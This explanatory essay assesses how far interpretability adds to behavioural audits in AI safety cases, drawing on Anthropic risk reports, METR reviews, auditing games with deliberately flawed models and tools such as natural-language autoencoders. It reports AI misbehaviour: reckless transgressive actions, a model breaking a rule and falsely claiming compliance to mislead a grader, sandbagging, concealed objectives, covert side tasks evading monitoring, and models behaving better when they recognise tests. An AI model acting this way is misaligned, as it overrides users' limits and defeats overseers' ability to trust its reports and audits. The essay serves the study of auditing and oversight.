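In June 2026, Anthropic reported in a system card that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Behavioural tests can reveal such actions, but they can't easily show whether the model knows they are transgressive. This matters because teaching a model which actions are transgressive would not help much if it already knows.

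For some later models, Anthropic has relied on comparisons with their predecessors. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. The card also reports no new concerning alignment properties.

The table compares the uses of interpretability described above. The last column is a judgement about the arguments, which Anthropic does not itself make.

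| Model | What the internals support | Method | Anthropic's confidence | Would the conclusion hold without them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Nothing significant | None | Not applicable | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 | It has no coherent misaligned goals active in many contexts | Open-ended investigation | "Likely, though not certain" to have caught them | Probably, because tests and monitoring also support it |
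| Opus 4.6 | Awareness of being tested does not distort the results much | Steering | Risk "adequately managed" | Less securely |
| Mythos 5 | It knows that some of its reckless actions are transgressive | Interpretability analyses | The analyses "indicate" this | The recklessness would still be visible, but not the awareness |

Anthropic's estimate of the overall risk has gone up. The Opus 4.8 system card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.8*, rates the alignment risk as very low but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The estimated risk has risen as models have become more capable, despite greater use of interpretability.

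### What outsiders have checked

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed both sabotage reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low but thought that Anthropic was overconfident about some of the evidence. METR objected that the model might have learned to recognise tests, or to pursue a misaligned goal, without writing about it in its chain of thought. Anthropic had no substantial evidence from the model's internals to answer this objection.

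The review also uncovered a mistake about the chain of thought. METR asked whether training had pressured the model to make its written reasoning look better, since a model trained that way might learn to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic says METR's questions helped speed up changes in how it trains its models.

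METR was more doubtful about one of the main claims in the 2026 report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's assessment, including the interpretability work, found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals in Opus 4.6, but marks METR as "Uncertain" on whether the model would have been unable to hide such goals. In the terms used here, METR accepted the audit's result but doubted that p was high enough for the result to mean much.

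METR expected models to be able to recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios and honeypots, and wanted a deeper analysis of how this affected their behaviour. It knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. It also complained that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would have counted as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a standard, it is hard to know which findings would have changed the conclusion.

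METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, though it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer can't have this evidence when deciding whether to release a model. The evidence also does little to rule out that a model is waiting for a better opportunity.

These reviews tested Anthropic's arguments more than its interpretability results. For the 2026 review, METR relied on Anthropic's documents, answers to more than two dozen questions, outside research and its own measurements of the model's abilities. METR does not list any examination of the model's activations or weights among its evidence, so the interpretability findings for Opus 4.6 are mostly Anthropic's account of its own model.

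Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 completed a secret side task without being caught 18% of the time when its reasoning was monitored. The company told METR privately that this behavioural experiment had methodological problems and that the true figure was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

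Outside reviewers may get more access in future. Anthropic changed its rules in April 2026 so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, can ask for outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators, with deeper access to models and internal information than outsiders usually get. If that access includes the models' internals, the evaluators could try to reproduce the interpretability results.

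### A standard that Anthropic set and then withdrew

Anthropic briefly had a public goal for interpretability evidence. It appeared in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that accompanies the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) records that in February the company aimed to use interpretability in alignment assessments by 1 October, in a way that produced "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had high confidence that it could meet the other parts of the goal, but only moderate confidence in this part. One difficulty was that interpretability work on a new model might not be finished by the model's release date.

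This goal is much weaker than a claim about all inputs, but including some interpretability in every assessment isn't enough to meet it. The interpretability results have to add something that behavioural tests would have missed. Researchers could measure this with model organisms. In one exercise, Anthropic's automated behavioural audit identified 7 of 10 models that had instructions to behave in odd ways. If an interpretability team found two of the other three, the combined catch rate would rise from 70% to 90%. Finding only the same seven would leave the rate at 70%, although the team might have explained the behaviour better.

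Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October 2026. It wrote that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It didn't say in that explanation whether the evidence provided more than behavioural methods could. Anthropic also acknowledged that it hadn't tested its alignment arguments against model organisms as much as it had intended.

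Other parts of the same update make more definite comparisons. Anthropic met its goal of building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards, and judged the system against the best attacks that people had submitted for rewards. The system did at least as well in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic also stopped routinely running an extra check of its training data because the check had found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Comparing audits with and without interpretability tools in a similar way would show more clearly what the tools add.

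Anthropic (2026) has not yet replaced the retired goal. Its current roadmap contains dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but none for alignment or interpretability. The company still expects to carry out systematic alignment audits consistently by early 2027, and plans to publish more about which alignment goals are most effective. It has not yet published a standard that future interpretability evidence would have to meet.

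### Whether a full safety case is worth the effort

The pilot report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to Bowman. By the time it was finished, Anthropic had newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that the report did not cover. Anthropic also listed changes that could undermine the report's argument, including an improvement in reasoning equal to at least three months of progress at the early 2025 rate. A developer who needs six months to write a safety case will struggle to keep it up to date if three months of progress can undermine it.

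Building on an earlier case, as Anthropic did for Opus 5, takes much less work, but the comparison is only useful if the models are similar enough. METR thought Opus 4.6 might have changed too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about the new one. Small increases in risk could also add up over a series of models, even if each model looks much like the one before.

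Safety arguments are usually divided into claims that a model can't do serious harm (capability), that it won't try (alignment), and that safeguards would stop it if it did (control). Bowman found this division inadequate for current models. Opus 4 could already do worrying things without monitoring, its alignment was imperfect, and the safeguards were incomplete. The pilot report therefore used all three kinds of argument and examined nine specific routes to catastrophe one at a time.

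Preparing the report had benefits even though Opus 4 wasn't capable enough for Anthropic's policy to require it. The work prompted the correction about chain-of-thought training and helped Anthropic identify easy ways to reduce risk. Anthropic estimated that automatically monitoring most internal use of the models, with the ability to intervene when something looked suspicious, could cut the risk by more than a factor of ten. A developer might learn this from a safety case even if its conclusion wasn't convincing.

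A published case can still reach a conclusion stronger than its evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about a different danger, models automating research. Feakins and colleagues' complaint about starting from a finished model applies here too, because a developer who has already built a model has a strong incentive to find it safe enough to use.

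But METR could criticise that conclusion only because Anthropic had written down its reasoning and shared it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) says he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot of information it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He was more critical of Google in *Claude Opus 4.5*, where he compared its account of its Gemini 3 Pro tests with Anthropic's much longer system card and complained that Google often described a test without giving the result. Outside readers can't judge how much a test contributes to a safety argument without knowing the result, whether the test examines behaviour or internals.

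## How well audits with model internals find hidden problems

Anthropic's risk reports give no detection rates, so most of the evidence on how often audits succeed comes from experiments with model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Auditors who use a model's internals often find the planted flaw. But good prompting methods have often done as well or better, and the results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw.

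### Looking for a planted goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game for language models (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They used specially written training documents to give a model a hidden objective, *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks's team also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

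Only some teams could use sparse autoencoders, as Neel Nanda explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and a team that had them won. Its one member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work, so those colleagues formed a separate team, which did less well. Marks's team also introduced a method that needs no access to internals. Auditors make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and that message may reveal something the model would conceal when answering as the assistant.

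Nanda's team admires the auditing game but thinks the training data made the search easier. The auditors received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, because they were the ones used to instill the objective. Some of the solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. Developers who audit their own models also have the training data, but if a goal arose by accident, there may be no document that describes it.

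The result is also weak evidence about the detection rate p, because all four teams examined the same model. Three successes out of four show how well different auditors did on one flaw. The game included no sound models, so it couldn't measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

### Decoys and false alarms

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team built five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the referee confirm that they could do better. The other three were not sandbagging, but the red team could give them odd, harmless habits to confuse the blue team.

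The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes for deception. It classified one model out of five correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. If it had called every model sound, it would have got three right.

Taylor and colleagues blame this mainly on the transcripts and prompting experiments, which made harmless habits look suspicious. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tasks. But some of the harmless habits also triggered them, and the blue team found it hard to judge how much to trust the probes.

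In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability. This exposed the sandbagging model that the blue team had missed, but the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the blue team still classified only two of the five correctly. The method may be enough for a developer who only wants to know what her model can do, because she can remove sandbagging without first detecting it. Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be easier to restore in models with passwords than in models that underperform strategically.

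After the game, when both teams knew the answers, they tried other methods, including sparse autoencoders. Some looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues found no strong evidence that these methods would have changed the result. They also say that one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Fifty-six models with known flaws

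Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. Half of the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from documents that described it.

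The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model it was investigating. The table shows its success rate with chat alone and with chat plus some of the additional tools.

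| Tool added to ordinary chat | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a second model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the reply begins, with prompts from a second model | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a standard automated audit | No | 30.9% |
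| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The tools that used internals helped with only some of the models. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the average success rate was 46.9% with these tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from demonstrations, and they lowered the agent's success rate by three to four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, averaged over all the behaviours.

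Autoencoders did make a large difference in one case. A model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation showed this only when someone asked about specific legislation. The agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed towards regulation and criticism of government. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. None of the tools for examining the model's internals helped the agent find this. When the agent made the model write users' messages, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in nearly every run.

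The agent was part of the problem. One model cheated at programming tasks by writing code that passed only the tests it had seen. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Steering towards honesty often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. A more capable agent might use the same evidence better, so the benchmark could underestimate what the tools can do.

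None of these percentages is the detection rate that a safety case needs. The agent was told that every model had a hidden behaviour, and the benchmark includes no models without one, so it can't measure false alarms. In a real audit, someone would also have to check all ten guesses. Repeating the audit would raise the success rate but add more guesses to check. If the agent finds a behaviour in one run out of 16 on average, 16 new runs would have about a 64% chance of finding it at least once and would produce 160 guesses.

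### Descriptions of activations in words

A newer kind of tool gives auditors sentences instead of lists of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. One copy receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The other copy receives only the description and produces ĥ, its best reconstruction of the activation. Training reduces the average of

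‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the two, so a description that omits something important about the activation tends to score badly. The finished tools captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic has used these descriptions in audits of real models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, even before the prompt gave any plausible reason to think so. This led the researchers to search for faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

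In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code claiming that it had not. According to the descriptions, the model was thinking about how to mislead whoever graded its work, though it never mentioned a grader in its output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on the reward-hacking model from Marks's game. AI agents given the descriptions were better at finding the root cause of the model's behaviour than agents without them, and they could succeed without seeing the training data. This partly answers Nanda's objection, although researchers had planted the flaw.

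#### How often the descriptions are wrong

A substantial share of the claims in the descriptions are false, and more training did not reduce that share. The descriptions are more reliable about general themes than about details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the tool named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recur at several nearby positions in a text are also more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text the model was reading, but they had no such check for claims about what the model was thinking, which matter most to an auditor.

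To study evaluation awareness, they couldn't observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so they changed things that ought to affect that belief, such as by making test scenarios more realistic. The descriptions then mentioned tests less often, as they should if they reflect what the model believes. On 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work by Anthropic's staff, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

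*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Qwen had to infer a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. The descriptions therefore brought out knowledge that the model had but could not state directly. However, the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a strong model would have less need of the descriptions.

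The results were weaker on why a model did what it did, which matters more for audits. The researchers used a symbol to mark the right answer to 30 multiple-choice questions, then used it to mark a wrong answer to the next one. When Qwen got that question wrong, they used the descriptions to judge whether the symbol had misled it. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the method raised performance on this test. Bazzani and Mossing cite a separate study that compared several ways of using activations to predict whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. None did better than reading the transcript.

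Adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions. Applying the same rewards and penalties throughout training made the descriptions vague. Long training could also reduce how much the descriptions revealed about a model's mathematical reasoning, even as the reconstructed activations became more accurate. A description can help to rebuild an activation by repeating the text that produced it, but this gives an auditor no new information.

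#### Comparisons with reading the transcript

This possibility makes many of the published scores hard to interpret. A tool that works out what the text said and answers from that may appear to have read the model's thoughts. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites research showing that a program can solve existing benchmarks for these tools from the conversation alone. It also describes an experiment in which one tool's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the tool did.

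A fairer test uses information that the text does not contain. Researchers have trained models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of the models' activations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions across twelve such models. Even at the 14% rate, an auditor who read 20 positions would see the word at least once about 95% of the time if the positions were independent. She would still have to recognise it among the other words. Describing how a model's activations differ from those of the original model may make this easier. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovered the secret word this way for most of their models. This method requires a version of the model from before the flaw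 appeared.

Activation oracles, which answer specific questions about activations, have similar problems. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which introduced them, describes a test in which a model made 14 claims about a film, three of them wrong. The oracle expressed low confidence in three claims, two of which were wrong. But asking the model follow-up questions about its own accuracy worked about as well. The paper presents this as an anecdote and does not pursue it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes a benchmark that penalises oracles for vague answers and invented details, two of the main complaints about them. An early improvement to the training made the problem of invented details worse, apparently because the oracle began to make more specific claims.

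An auditor could cope with an oracle's frequent errors if she knew which answers to doubt, but current oracles don't provide a reliable measure of confidence, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language* (2026). The oracles tested were almost always right about a person's gender but got few answers right on a task about invented people. An auditor who trusted an oracle because it did well on one task could be badly misled on another.

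### Steering a model that recognises tests

Internals can also help an audit indirectly, by making its behavioural tests more realistic. The best-known example is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. Anthropic gave the model 100 honeypots, such as a chance to delete incriminating files while nobody was keeping a log. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but more than 80% of its responses included a remark that the situation looked like a test.

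Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how the model would behave if it were less suspicious. They looked for directions in its activations that might represent suspicion. For one of these directions, they recorded the activations for a sentence about an AI undergoing testing and subtracted the activations for a sentence about an AI having a conversation with a user. Call the difference v. While the model worked through a honeypot, they replaced each activation h with

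h − cv,

where c sets the strength of the change. If c is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. They chose c by trial and error.

They tried 14 directions, ten from sparse autoencoder features and four from pairs of sentences like these. All 14 made the model mention tests less often. With the most effective directions, it misbehaved in 8% to 9% of the honeypots, but with most of the others the rate was zero or between 1% and 5%. When the researchers subtracted ten randomly chosen autoencoder features at the same strength as the ten selected ones, the model never misbehaved, so the misbehavior wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. This comparison is less exact for the sentence-pair directions, because their strengths varied.

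Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. This could happen without deception, because a scenario that looks like an ethics test might make the model more likely to apply its ethical principles.

The figure of 8% is not necessarily the rate at which the model would misbehave if it believed the honeypots were real. The direction might contain something besides awareness of being tested. Suppose that

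v = t + g,

where t represents the belief that this is a test and g represents a tendency to behave well. Subtracting v then removes some of both. The model might start to misbehave because it has lost g, even if its beliefs about the test had no effect on its behaviour.

Anthropic can't rule this out, but thinks it unlikely, because the pairs of sentences don't mention good or bad behaviour and the autoencoder features don't seem to be about ethics. Its tests involving financial crime provide some further evidence. In these, the model mentioned being tested only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, with or without steering. If the directions had carried a strong general tendency to behave well, subtracting them should probably have caused some misbehaviour there too. But those scenarios may just have been less likely to prompt misbehaviour.

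Anthropic also found that, in an earlier version of the model, some of the features weakly predicted good behaviour without steering. This doesn't settle the question, since a feature that combined awareness with good behaviour would predict it too. A more direct check would be to subtract the direction in situations where the model has no reason to suspect a test, and see whether it behaves worse.

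The experiment showed that zero failures in 100 honeypots was weaker evidence than it appeared, and it gave Anthropic a reason to build more realistic tests. But it can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how the model would really have behaved.

### What a clean audit is worth

The earlier calculation for 1,000 models assumed that the audit never raised a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is f, and π is the probability that the model had a hidden flaw before the audit, Bayes' rule gives

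P(flaw | clean audit) = π(1 − p) / [π(1 − p) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

If π is 10%, p is 80% and f is 5%, the numerator is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the other term in the denominator is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The probability that the model still has a flaw is therefore 0.02/0.875, or about 2.3%. If the audit actually detects only 20% of flaws, the probability is 0.08/0.935, or about 8.6%, only slightly below the 10% before the audit. A developer who thought p was 80% would then underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of almost four.

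The table shows the probability of a hidden flaw after a clean audit for other starting points, with the false alarm rate still at 5%.

| Probability before the audit | p = 80% | p = 50% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 17% | 34% | 46% |

The false alarm rate matters more when an audit finds something. If a model has a 10% chance of being flawed before the audit, failing the better of the two audits raises that chance to 64%. Failing the worse one raises it to 31%, so the developer would usually be investigating a sound model.

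#### Combining audits

As with Nanda's layers of defence, a second audit helps only if it catches flaws that the first one misses. If two audits each miss 20% of flaws, 4% of flaws get past both when the misses are independent, and 20% do when both audits miss the same flaws. If the chance of a flaw is 10% before the audits, two clean results lower it to about 0.5% when the misses are independent, but leave it at more than 2% when they coincide.

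Two audits can miss the same flaws even when their methods have nothing in common, because some flaws are harder for every method to find. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, and each audit misses 2% of those, while the other half are hard, and each audit misses 38%. Each audit then misses 20% overall. If the two audits are independent for any particular flaw, they will both miss 0.04% of the easy flaws and about 14% of the hard ones. The combined miss rate is about 7%, nearly twice the 4% a developer would get by multiplying the overall rates.

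Some hidden flaws seem much harder to find than others. In AuditBench, the average success rate across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Tools that use internals add most when they catch flaws that prompting misses, but in the two cases that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail, the best prompting tools found everything those tools did.

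### Planted flaws and natural ones

Every detection rate in this field comes from flaws that researchers planted, and the rate for flaws that arise naturally could be higher or lower. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, easily interpreted part of its activations. A flaw that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out and harder to find. Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, think their red team may have produced sandbagging that is harder to detect than the accidental kind. The red team trained it directly into the models, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing that someone could read.

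Detection rates can also depend on choices that have little to do with the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical models with planted biases and an AI agent that tried to identify them. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often the agent found it by prompting (correlation 0.79). A team that happened to build models that often state their biases would therefore report a high detection rate for prompting. Tools that used internals showed no consistent pattern. They revealed less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their original conversational quality, but more about racial bias in models that were more accurate on medical questions.

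AuditBench suggests testing every tool on many types of organism, since nobody knows which type is most like a future model with a real flaw. This would show how much p varies across types, but not where a natural flaw would fall in that range. A model that deliberately concealed its reasoning from monitors could be harder to audit than any of the organisms.

Natural flaws have turned up in real audits, including the misplaced Russian replies and the false claim about macros. These cases show that researchers can learn something from internals about problems that nobody planted. But in the Russian case, people had already noticed the strange behaviour, and the descriptions helped them explain it. The cases also can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many natural flaws the same audits missed.

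## Whether work toward all-input claims is still worth funding

Nobody has proved a useful all-input claim about a language model. A funder still has to decide whether the next grant should go to people who are trying, or to audits, monitoring or something else. Roughly,

benefit = s × d,

where s is how much the extra work raises the chance of success before dangerous systems arrive, and d is how much success would lower the probability of a catastrophe. Timelines, crowding and automation mostly affect s, and some sceptics think s is close to zero whatever anyone spends.

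### Time

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It thinks advanced AI could plausibly arrive in two to five years, and it particularly values work that would help by then. If advanced AI arrives that soon, today's researchers have their best chance to influence it, and today's models are better stand-ins for the dangerous ones. The team would want quick feedback even if advanced AI were 20 years away, because it believes that long projects can usually be divided into shorter steps.

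Some companies expect even less time. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists when the leaders of large AI developers expect to fully automate AI research. Their answers include mid-2027, March 2028, and a range from 2028 to 2035.

Suppose a proof method needs eight years of work, and a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that dangerous systems will take longer than that to arrive. The project then has 30% of the expected value it would have with no deadline. That could still justify a grant if success would be valuable enough, but an equally good project that needed only two years would be a better choice.

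Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, thinks the urgency is a reason to start now. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects other safety work to give researchers months or years, not decades, to find a new approach. He also expects that period to be chaotic, with immediate threats taking up most of the available attention, so he wants researchers to develop the new approach in advance.

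Christiano argues that people can usefully think this far ahead, and points to an essay he wrote in 2016 that he considers a good description of AI in 2026. But predicting what future systems will be like is easier than developing a method that works on them.

### Crowding

Nanda's team thinks the field does too much curiosity-driven basic science, because many researchers find that work most appealing. The team is less sure whether the field also does too much ambitious reverse engineering. Researchers often discuss it, but the team finds it hard to tell how many actually do it.

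Work on all-input claims is narrower still. ARC carried out or paid for much of the research on proofs and estimates described earlier, and Christiano thinks the safety community undervalues such work. He and Nanda's team could both be right, because there may be too many people reverse-engineering parts of models and too few trying to turn explanations into claims about every input.

Money is becoming less scarce. Figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) suggest that the main AI safety funders gave more than $500 million in 2025 and will give around $1.8 billion in 2026, though many of them are guesses and some grants may be counted twice. The head of AI safety grants at the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them,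 and that staff time is the main limit on her own team.

An extra grant for all-input work may therefore take little away from audits, but moving an experienced interpretability researcher from auditing to proofs leaves a gap that is hard to fill. Recruiting a mathematician who would otherwise have stayed in number theory avoids this problem. Nanda's team similarly advises researchers to choose projects that suit their skills, although it expects that advice to lead most interpretability researchers towards practical work.

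### The size of an unlikely success

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. ARC wants to explain automatically why a trained model behaves as it does and use the explanation to predict how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* lists the worst case as the target of this research, so the research is close to work on all-input claims. Christiano puts ambitious interpretability in the same category, but thinks ARC's approach is considerably more likely to succeed.

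Christiano's 10% depends on two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be right, is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists generally assume. The second is riskier, and he gives it less than even odds. It is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Training now finds much more complicated patterns by automatic search, and ARC hopes that a similar search can find the explanations.

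He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He doesn't give a full calculation, but the formula above shows what the estimate requires. If success would halve the risk, from 20% to 10%, then d is 10 percentage points. To reduce the risk by 0.4 points, ARC's work in those years would have to raise the chance of success, s, by 4 points. Smaller benefits along the way would lower the requirement somewhat.

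If s were 0.4 points, the reduction would be 0.04 points. An auditing project with an even chance of lowering the risk by 0.2 points would then be worth more than twice as much, but a quarter as much if Christiano's figure is right. Nobody can estimate s to within a factor of ten, so the calculation doesn't show which project is worth more. Christiano was also recruiting staff when he published his estimate.

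Some funders deliberately support projects that are unlikely to succeed. EA Funds, which makes grants to early-stage projects, expects most of them to achieve little and a few large successes to make up for the rest. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) cites Timaeus as a success. Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, started in 2023 with a $143,000 grant and later merged into an organisation that received $160 million. But this shows only that a larger funder liked the work, and doesn't show that any model is safer.

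The two camps are closer on funding than their arguments suggest, since both want all-input work to continue without dominating the field. Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, with "a bit of effort" for fundamentally new methods. Nanda's team thinks some fraction of the field should ideally pursue curiosity-driven science.

### Whether AI researchers could finish the work

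If AI systems will soon do years of research in a month, work that people do now may hardly matter. Suppose that in the two years before dangerous systems arrive, AI systems do ten times as much research as people would in the same time. Two earlier years of human research would then add only 10% to what the AI systems do.

This calculation treats all research as interchangeable. One reason to start early, given in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), is that human work now could make early AI assistants more reliable and prepare the research for them to take over. Christiano adds that AI systems may be good at well-defined tasks while their strategic and conceptual work remains "slop" that looks good in the short term. People might also be unable to understand an AI's solution in an unfamiliar field quickly enough to trust it. If so, the most useful human work now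 is to turn vague goals into problems with checkable answers.

ARC's research is fairly well suited to help from AI, because an AI can propose an estimate of how a network behaves and researchers can check it by running the network. This check doesn't work for the rarest failures, which matter most for a safety case. A computer can check a formal proof without waiting for a failure, but people still have to decide whether the theorem describes the harm they care about.

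The evidence from 2026 on automating this research is mostly about plans. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and Christiano says that language models can increasingly automate their technical work. He was hiring someone to lead this, but gave no figures for how much it speeds up the research. Resolution, a new non-profit built around former members of Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, is relying heavily on automation. Its launch announcement leaves open whether automated research can make progress fast enough. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, one of the theorists who joined says that they want to try speeding up their work with AI, but that it isn't clear how much this will help. The theorist also worried that automating alignment research could make AI more capable in general, but thought Resolution would probably avoid this.

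Interpretability researchers have more direct measurements of what AI can do, but on narrower tasks. In AuditBench and the study of individual weights, AI produced and tested large numbers of simple hypotheses, many of them wrong. Neither experiment shows that AI can find the missing idea needed for a proof about a whole network.

If the companies' forecasts are right, fully automated research may arrive only shortly before the systems the proofs are meant to cover. That is a reason to prepare now, at least for the parts of the problem that nobody has yet stated precisely.

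### Doubts about the whole enterprise

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott want the field to scale down mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will fail. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, they compare a neural network to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following each molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, with its terabytes of weights, to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If someone could, they argue, the model itself could probably be much smaller.

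This is less damaging to all-input claims than it may seem, because a person doesn't need to hold an explanation in her head if a computer can check it, and ruling out one kind of behaviour may not require explaining all the others. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases is harder to answer. A short explanation leaves out the exceptions, where many of the risks are, and a single exception makes an all-input claim false. The compact proofs had a similar trade-off, since the shorter ones guaranteed much less accuracy.

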